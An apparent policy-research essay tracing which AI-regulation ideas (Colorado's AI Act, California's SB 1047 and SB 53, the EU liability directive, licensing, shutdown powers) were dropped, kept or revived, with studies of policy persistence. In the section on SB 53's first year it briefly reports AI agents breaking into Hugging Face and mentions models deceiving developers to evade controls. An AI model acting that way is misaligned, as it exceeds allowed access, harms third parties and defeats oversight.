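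Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block Colorado's AI Act. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its four constitutional claims, which are that the act regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague, treated people unequally, and would force xAI to change what its Grok model says. The vagueness claim looks partly weak, because the bill defines at some length two of the terms xAI called undefined, "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk artificial intelligence system". It doesn't define "historical discrimination", which xAI also listed.

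That term comes from an exception in the act that let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department joined the case two weeks after xAI filed it, arguing that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while allowing some deliberate ones. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, as both xAI and the attorney general had asked.

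Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuits can't have started the rewrite, because the working group had already published its proposal, but they may have helped to finish it. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration and notes that reform had stalled in two earlier legislative cycles and a special session. But the approaching start date also put pressure on legislators, and no court ruled on the claims.

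### What Colorado removed and kept

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programme, impact assessments, yearly reviews | Deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Public statements about high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Removed |
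| Telling people they are interacting with AI | Any business whose AI interacts with consumers | Removed |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, in shorter form |
| Notice that AI influences a decision | Required | Kept |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
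| Decisions about legal services | Covered | Not covered |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The drafters clearly worked from the old act. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still requires developers to describe "known harmful or inappropriate uses" of their systems, and its list of exempt technologies still has "internet domain registration" next to "internet website loading". New provisions require courts to divide the blame for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and prevent contracts from shifting the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other.

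Suppose a large retailer in Denver uses software to rank job applicants, and the software ranks people over 50 well below younger people with the same experience. Under the 2024 act, the retailer would have had to look for such a pattern in its impact assessment and again every year. Under the replacement, it must tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. A rejected 55-year-old can have her own case reviewed, but nobody has to check the ranking as a whole. She can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, though she will have a harder time learning that the pattern exists.

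A year earlier, Trump's OMB had made nearly the opposite choice for federal agencies, keeping impact assessments and dropping notices. But both rewrites cut back the provisions on discrimination.

The judge's order also covers any law that replaces the 2024 act, so the replacement isn't safe either (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). In early October enforcement was still suspended, and the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on new rules for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). In July the Trump administration was still attacking the 2024 act in a federal proposal, although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

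Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty of care in early 2025, before the original was dropped, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March.

### Nine clauses of SB 1047

The text that California's legislature passed in August 2024 is in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Nine of its main clauses can be checked against the American frontier laws and bills of the following two years:

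| Clause in SB 1047 | Nearest later match | Result | Same legal force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | No, since courts can't judge its quality |
| Yearly independent audit | Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | No, since it covers fewer duties |
| Incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Nearly |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | Enacted | Nearly |
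| Public computing cluster | SB 53 | Enacted | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | AI Kill Switch Act | Pending, in a planned bill | Undecided |
| Liability for unreasonable risk | None in the same form | Absent | No |
| Signed compliance statements | None | Absent | No |
| Duties on cloud providers | None in the same form | Absent | No |

Legislators have enacted five of the nine ideas somewhere, one is pending and three are absent. Counting the shutdown clause as pending is generous, because in November Representative Ted Lieu was still only planning to push for the bill. Counting it as absent would raise that number to four.

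Far fewer clauses count as surviving if they must keep the same legal force. Under SB 1047, a court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, whereas SB 53 leaves the quality of the framework to the developer. Illinois's auditors also check less than SB 1047's auditors, who would have assessed whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

Two of SB 1047's provisions returned in narrower form. New York and Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But SB 1047 counted any theft or escape of a model's weights that increased the risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 generally requires that someone has been hurt, and New York copied most of SB 53. SB 1047's whistleblower protections extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, while SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks.

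The clause on CalCompute, the public computing cluster, is therefore the only one with the same force in both texts, and it places no requirements on developers. Both texts set up a group to plan the cluster, but only if the legislature provides the money.

Legal force is hard to reduce to yes or no, though. SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would usually have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's. But California could have imposed that fine only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, it can fine a large developer for not publishing its framework. So although SB 53 is much weaker against a dangerous release, it is easier to use against a developer that is careless with its paperwork.

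The three absent clauses differ in how completely they have gone:

- The liability clause, SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, got no further than New York, where Governor Hochul had it removed. Two pending bills in Congress, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, which is a much narrower liability.
- The compliance statement was a yearly document in which a senior officer assessed the harm a model could cause and the chance that the protocol wouldn't prevent it. Developers now publish some of that content in reports on new models, but no officer has to sign a statement that the company complies.
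- Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to, and be able to shut them down. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips also gives operators a reason to find out who their customers are. But it is about China, and an American start-up could train a model above the threshold without anyone asking.

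This list leaves out some ideas that were cut from bills during negotiation. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill with a state Frontier Model Division, auditors accredited by that division, and public price lists for access to models and computing clusters. Legislators dropped all three before the final vote. (The passed bill skips section 22605, which had contained the pricing rule.) New York's new office and California's registry of auditors have since introduced something similar to the first two, but the price lists have not returned.

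### Licences for developers

A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an authority approves the person or product involved. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended one for powerful AI models. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

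Legislators soon began denying that their bills would create licensing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in June 2024 that SB 1047 "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". Trump's June 2026 order on testing models also states that it should not be read as authority for a licence. In September 2025, however, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep advanced models off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme. That requirement would work much like a licence, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

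The bills of autumn 2026 bring back parts of the idea. Under the FRONTIER bill, the government would license outside verifiers, while large developers would only have to register. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two stronger proposals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

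These are closer to moratoriums than to licences. But if an agency ended the pause by approving models one at a time, that would in effect be licensing. Khanna's position is also a reason not to read too much into who opposes an idea at a given moment. In August 2024 he signed a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, a far milder bill.

### The EU's AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm involving AI. Such a claimant normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how the system works. The directive would have helped in two ways:

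1. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system.
2. If the claimant proved a relevant fault, and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could presume that one caused the other. The company could then try to disprove it.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National governments and the European Parliament had never adopted it, so no claimant ever used it.

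Both devices remain in EU law through the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers software and has its own rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defective products, so it won't help someone denied a job by a biased system. It is also poor evidence that the devices were carried over from the AI Liability Directive, because the Commission proposed both directives on the same day.

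### Shutdown powers and other late returns

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model's training and every copy they controlled. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Both use the word "capability", but it is too common to prove that Lieu's bill borrowed from SB 1047. Anyone worried about runaway AI might think of an off switch, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave legislators a new reason to.

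The FRONTIER bill would instead let the government stop a model without requiring the developer to build a switch. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days if a model seemed to present an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

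This is the closest any pending bill comes to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. But its threshold is much higher, and nothing is illegal until the Secretary acts. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Commerce might have found it harder to use export controls to shut off Anthropic's Fable 5.

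Two years is a short time in which to conclude that an idea is gone for good. A December 2025 version of the SB 1047 tally would have marked audits as absent, but Illinois enacted an audit requirement seven months later. The claim that every lost idea will eventually return can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline. The end of 2028 would be a reasonable one for SB 1047's missing clauses, since the next Congress will have finished by then and the first Illinois audits should have taken place.

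### What the losers have in common

Cost to companies explains less than one might expect about which ideas disappeared. Illinois law now requires independent audits, which are expensive, while the signed compliance statement has disappeared even though it is cheap. Industry support for the Illinois bill may explain why the audit requirement survived, but that explanation is more about lobbying than cost.

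Partisan association may partly explain the retreat from rules on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department attacked Colorado's act as "woke DEI ideology", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), and OMB removed language similar to the act's from its own rules. But Democrats led the retreat in Colorado. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement, and he described the first as "pretty aggressive" to CBS News. Licensing made no progress even though it had a Republican co-author from the start.

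A lack of existing industry practice doesn't distinguish the ideas that failed from those that lasted very well either. Colorado's risk programmes could have followed published standards. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul not to deploy models with intolerable risks, yet no state has made a similar promise binding. Audit requirements passed even though trade groups said there was hardly anyone to carry out the audits.

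Licensing, the Frontier Model Division and the commission in California's SB 813 all depended on a new agency, which counted against them. But Colorado's act relied on the state's existing attorney general, and New York has created an office for its frontier law.

Many of the lost provisions would have let a court or an official decide whether a company's conduct was good enough. They include Colorado's duty of care, the release ban in California and New York, the Liability Directive's help for people bringing fault-based claims, and developer licensing. Many of the surviving provisions instead require companies to document, publish or report information. Even the Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Companies may object less to disclosure than to an outsider's judgement because they can control what they disclose.

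That pattern deserves only modest confidence. It doesn't explain why signed statements and customer checks by cloud providers were lost. The EU's AI Act is also a clear exception, since the Commission can already fine developers that fail to reduce systemic risk. The cases aren't independent, because New York borrowed from both California bills. There are also fewer cases than the 16 ways four yes-or-no explanations can combine, so it is easy to find a fifth explanation that seems to fit.

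The FRONTIER bill is a better test because its outcome is still unknown. If the pattern is real, any version that Congress enacts will probably keep the frameworks, incident reports and compliance audits. The first provisions to weaken or disappear will probably be the Secretary's emergency orders and the verifiers' power to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable.

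## What enactment adds to a draft

AI laws are too few and too new to show whether drafts or enacted measures have more lasting effects. Researchers have followed policies in other fields for much longer and found that old drafts supply text for later laws, sometimes a great deal of it. But they also found that a proposal that narrowly passes is about twice as likely to be in force a century later as one that narrowly fails.

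### Ideas waiting for an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how old proposals come back, in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. He thought problems, solutions and political moods develop separately, and that a major change becomes possible when the three briefly line up. When politicians turn to a problem, they usually don't have time to invent a solution, so they pick one that specialists have already worked out.

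Kingdon called the stock of ideas held by policy specialists a "policy primeval soup". In the passage reproduced in University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, he describes specialists drafting proposals, amending them after hearing reactions and floating them again. New elements appear, but the soup changes more through new combinations of old ones. The FRONTIER bill, which combines an Illinois audit clause with Californian definitions, fits that description well.

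The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point more bluntly in a 1982 preface, quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought his own side's job was to keep alternatives available until politicians needed them.

Both accounts support the claim that drafts get reused. Neither supports the drafts-only claim, since Friedman wanted his ideas kept alive so that governments would eventually adopt them. The accounts are also hard to test, because any idea a government adopts was presumably already available, and people tend to forget the ideas that were never adopted.

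### How software finds a copied clause

A better test is to search large numbers of bills for shared text. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) did this in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, using an algorithm that biologists use to compare genes. The algorithm starts from ten consecutive words that two bills share and works outwards one character at a time, adding points for matches and subtracting them for differences.

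Take two invented bills on delivery drones:

- Bill A: "An operator shall keep a complete written record of every test flight for five years."
- Bill B: "An operator shall keep a complete written record of every flight for nine years."

The first ten words match. With capitals and punctuation removed, the scoring goes like this:

| Feature | Count | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching characters, including spaces | 77 | 2 | 154 |
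| Mismatched characters, in "five" and "nine" | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Gap where Bill B lacks "test" | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Characters in that gap, including a space | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Score | | | 144.5 |

Wilkerson and colleagues looked for scores above 1,046. At two points per matching character, a score that high requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 90 words, so clauses as short as these could never reach it. The score also measures wording, not meaning. If Bill B said that an operator "shall not keep" the record, the score would fall by only seven more points, even though the change would reverse the duty.

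### Where the Affordable Care Act came from

The researchers applied the method to the Affordable Care Act, the health reform that President Obama signed in 2010. They collected 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills from that two-year Congress and divided them into 119,704 sections. A quick filter cut the 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections to about 1.6 million worth scoring.

To check the method, three people read 3,400 of the matching passages and judged which shared a policy idea. The software found 97% of the shared ideas, but about a third of the passages it flagged did not share one. Most of those were boilerplate, the stock wording drafters use to set up a commission or request a report. The researchers then trained the software to recognise more of this wording.

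Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 match text in 204 earlier bills (232 according to the paper's discussion section). Only four of those bills became law. One section, which requires employers to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk, matches bills by two Democrats, Jeff Merkley and Carolyn Maloney. Maloney's website confirms the borrowing. Another part matches a nursing home bill by Charles Grassley, a Republican. Democratic leaders kept his language even after he said he would vote against the reform.

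LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* calls a proposal a "hitchhiker" when a legislator who can't pass it as their own bill gets it into someone else's. The paper suggests that colleagues may judge a hitchhiker more on its merits because it attracts less attention than a separate bill would.

This is good evidence that drafts get reused, but the figure of 312 is weaker evidence of survival than it seems. The researchers searched only one Congress, so the text had to last only months. The largest sources were four committee versions of the same health reform, which "failed" only because Democratic leaders put the reform into a bill originally about mortgages for military personnel. The 124 sections that, by the researchers' count, match other bills published before any of the committee versions are better evidence of survival. Wilkerson and colleagues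 acknowledge that even for these sections, the method can't prove that anyone copied.

Across the whole Congress, 779 introduced bills, about 7% of the total, shared an idea with a later law. The researchers left out some subjects, such as public land and tariffs, where bills follow a standard form. Most drafts left no visible trace in law by the end of that Congress. The 312 sections affected patients and employers because Congress passed the act that contained them.

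### Copying from state to state

States copy each other too. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* describes a search tool that compares a state bill with bills from elsewhere. In its example, a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill matches a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly, differing mostly in formatting or spelling, such as "neurodeveolopmental". *Text as Policy* used a similar method to measure how alike state bills are, and checked the results against other evidence of similarity in three ways.

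DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had done so. In recent years, political alignment has mattered more. The frontier AI laws fit the newer pattern, since California, New York and Illinois don't border one another but all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Because this kind of study follows policies that some state has adopted, it can't show how far a policy would have spread as a draft.

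Nobody seems to have published a systematic text-reuse study of AI bills. It would take little computing, because the 1,134 AI bills that the trade group CCIA counted in 2025 make about 640,000 pairs, far fewer than the 7.2 billion pairs of congressional bill sections. But the usual settings would work badly. The definitions that SB 53 shares with the FRONTIER bill are short and might not reach the threshold for a match, and a number such as 10^26 wouldn't reach it on its own. A lower threshold would find more of these but produce more false matches. No setting would detect a template that kept its function but not its wording, such as government testing before release.

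### What a narrow win is worth

Comparing laws that passed with proposals that failed is misleading, because a popular idea is more likely both to pass and to last. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, got around this by studying close referendums in US states. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces his summary.

Suppose two states vote on the same bottle-deposit scheme, which gets 50.4% of the vote in one and 49.6% in the other. The scheme is about equally popular in both, and bad weather in one city could have changed either result. If only the first state has the scheme forty years later, its popularity at the time of the vote is unlikely to be the reason. One pair proves very little, but over hundreds of close votes, other differences between the places where a policy passed and those where it failed should roughly cancel out. Economists call this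 method a regression discontinuity design. They estimate how the chance that a policy is in force varies with its share of the vote, and look for a jump at the share needed to pass.

Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies that had passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points since 1900. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

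The winning and losing proposals didn't end up level, so the claim that only drafts last is wrong, at least for referendums. The 40% figure for the losing proposals is still encouraging for people who write drafts. Many of those proposals passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few years or decades, after which the gap largely stopped narrowing. The study doesn't show whether the later laws reused the old text or started afresh.

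A second study, *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023), suggests that advocates don't take full advantage of a defeat to improve their proposals. It compared towns that narrowly passed or narrowly rejected a measure to conserve land. Towns that rejected the measure went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums on average than towns that passed it. The study found no systematic pattern in how advocates changed their proposals before trying again, but voters seemed to respond well when advocates did make changes.

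Freitas-Groff also found a broadly similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation. But proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which also happened to SB 1047 when Wiener turned it into SB 53.

Some of this applies poorly to executive orders, because a president can revoke an order alone, while overturning a referendum usually takes another vote or an act of the legislature. Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention after the vote, and he found less persistence where he could expect interest to grow. Interest in AI has grown enormously since 2023, and Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. A 100-year estimate is also of limited use when the technology could make a rule obsolete in five. SB 53 is a closer match because it is a statute, but people keep arguing about its subject too.

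### Why some executive actions survive

A hostile successor doesn't undo every executive action. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) found that an executive order's survival depends partly on how close the current president is politically to the one who signed it, and on how firmly the order rests on a statute. Biden's AI order faced a successor who was politically distant from him. Its reporting duty had a statute behind it, the Defense Production Act, but that statute only permitted such a duty.

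Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that legal form doesn't fully explain why executive orders look more fragile than laws. An interest group too weak to get a law may get an executive order instead and later be too weak to defend it, while a group strong enough to get a law can also defend it. Orders would then look more fragile even if they were no easier to revoke than laws.

His two main examples are rules on abortion and cannabis. Republican presidents since Reagan have barred US funding for foreign organisations that promote abortion, and each Democratic president has lifted the ban. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that were legal under state law. Trump's attorney general withdrew those memos in January 2018, but two years later the department apparently still hadn't resumed prosecuting such businesses, which by then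 had money, customers and supporters in Congress.

A measure can strengthen the groups that later defend it, which Foster calls policy feedback. His evidence is a mathematical model and one detailed case, while Freitas-Groff studied hundreds of referendums and found no sign that enacting a policy increases support for it. Feedback may therefore be the exception, but it fits the AI cases fairly well. Biden's reporting duty gave no organised group anything to defend, and the companies that had to report were unlikely to campaign for it. Companies had come to value the AI Safety Institute's testing, however, and OpenAI objected when the White House sidelined CAISI, the institute's successor.

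The political scientist Eric Patashnik found something similar among statutes in his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also arranged to close the agency that had controlled fares and routes. Airlines then rebuilt their networks around hubs, which would have been very expensive to undo. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the committees and lobbyists behind those breaks remained, and Congress gradually added new tax breaks.

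On this view, a measure becomes harder to undo once people have reorganised their work around it. Colorado's AI Act never reached that point because legislators replaced it before it took effect, and BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. Federal agencies' lists of their AI uses survived a rewrite, but a statute also required them, so they didn't last through habit alone.

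### What only a measure in force can supply

Most obviously, enacting a measure adds compliance while it is in force. By the April 2026 deadline for risk checks on federal agencies' AI, the Department of Veterans Affairs had retired four systems or moved them back to an earlier stage. A draft memorandum would not have had that effect. Measures also come with staff and budgets, and the staff can keep working after the politics change, as CAISI's did.

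Court rulings also require an enacted measure. Federal judges decide actual disputes and don't advise on drafts, so nobody can find out before enactment whether a duty of care for AI developers is constitutional. But enactment doesn't guarantee a ruling. Colorado replaced its act before any court had ruled on xAI's claims, so legislators elsewhere still don't know whether those claims were sound.

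A measure in operation can also show whether an idea works. Wilkerson and colleagues recount how the duty to buy health insurance, the best-known part of Obama's reform, appeared in Republican bills in 1993 and became law in Massachusetts in 2006. When Congress took it up in 2009, the duty had been in force in Massachusetts for about two years. Congress could therefore draw on evidence that people would comply, as well as the design in the old bills.

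### The first year of SB 53

By the start of December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and there was still little public evidence of its effects. Companies have published their frameworks, but these documents don't show that anyone inside the companies acts differently.

The first dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The argument would have had no legal significance a few months earlier, when OpenAI's framework was a voluntary policy. It also exposed a practical weakness in the law, since a developer writes the text it must follow and can then dispute what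 it means. No public enforcement action seems to have followed.

Incident reports are harder to judge because developers send them to the state in confidence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its yearly summary until 2027, and until then outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, the state has received.

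SB 53 may not have required anyone to report the summer's most serious known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Most of the law's categories require an injury or a death, and nobody was physically hurt. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, so a lawyer could argue either way. Legislators could have spotted this gap from the text alone, but they now have a real case to test new wording against.

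Even less is on record about reporting under Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have published even a summary of the answers to its 2024 survey. Commerce proposed a rule on cloud providers' reports about their foreign customers but never put it into effect, so Ansari goes too far in also taking the order as proof that providers can make such reports.

Commerce may still have learned something from the survey. It later proposed a different test for deciding which computing clusters companies had to report, and companies' answers could have prompted the change, although officials could also have thought of it on their own. The state laws don't cover clusters, so whatever Commerce learned about them has gone unused.

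### The price of a gap

Suppose a rule prevents ten serious incidents a year. A president signs it, a successor revokes it after eighteen months, and Congress passes a similar rule three years after that. The rule prevented 15 incidents while it was in force, and 30 that it would have prevented happened during the gap. If the old draft helped Congress act six months sooner, the draft prevented another five.

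With these numbers, the draft would have had to save eighteen months to match what the first rule achieved before it was revoked. The comparison would favour the draft more if several states copied it, or if the revoked rule had been too weak to prevent much. The most important figure is how much time a draft saves, which nobody appears to have measured for any AI law. SB 53 passed about a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but we can't observe how long it would have taken if Wiener had started from scratch.

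For about eleven months, after Trump revoked Biden's order and before SB 53 took effect, no American law made frontier developers report their safety tests or publish a safety framework. Grok 3 and GPT-5 both came out in that period. Commerce had never finished its reporting rule, so the public probably lost less than this suggests, mainly the chance that the rule would be completed.

SB 53 didn't restore the federal reporting of test results that Biden's order had required. Under that order, federal officials received the results and could have compared one company's with another's. Under SB 53, California receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks.

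### Policy drafts and technical results

The argument from revocation compares policy with technical research, and a published bill does resemble a published method in some ways. Anyone can read and use it. Wilkerson and colleagues report that members of Congress customarily ask a sitting colleague before borrowing an idea, but no law requires them to. Later authors can improve the bill, as Wiener did when he clarified what counts towards the compute threshold. They can also copy its mistakes, as happens with borrowed software.

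The comparison is weaker for measuring progress. If a researcher claims a better way to detect when a model is lying, others can try it on the same set of lies and count the errors. The test may be poor, because lies staged in a laboratory may differ from the ones that matter, but people can at least agree on which method scored higher. Nobody has a similar test for a safety framework law, and whether SB 53 is better than SB 1047 depends on what one expects to go wrong.

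More laws won't necessarily make it easier to measure what enactment adds. The comparison that worked for referendums requires places where people live under different rules. Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California won't, but both states regulate the same few companies, and a company that prepares for an audit in Illinois will probably behave the same way in California.

If similar ideas would have appeared anyway, no single draft deserves much credit for them. Zhang and colleagues write that governments outside China are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks and how to prepare for them. In July 2025, the month the EU published its code of practice, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released their own voluntary framework. It has "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a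 model's development or release.

"Independently" is probably too strong, though. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, and a November 2025 report from a Chinese government-affiliated institute cites risk frameworks from the EU, Britain and the major developers. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators adopt a policy that American companies wrote first. Shared worries and shared documents both seem to have contributed, but it is hard to say how much each did without drafting records.

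Opponents can also draw on the same drafts, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER bill's preemption clause did. Similarly, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into popular products, which sped up the race to build stronger ones. But a safety technique still works for everyone else when a competitor uses it, whereas the FRONTIER bill would preempt SB 53's framework duty while borrowing its definitions.
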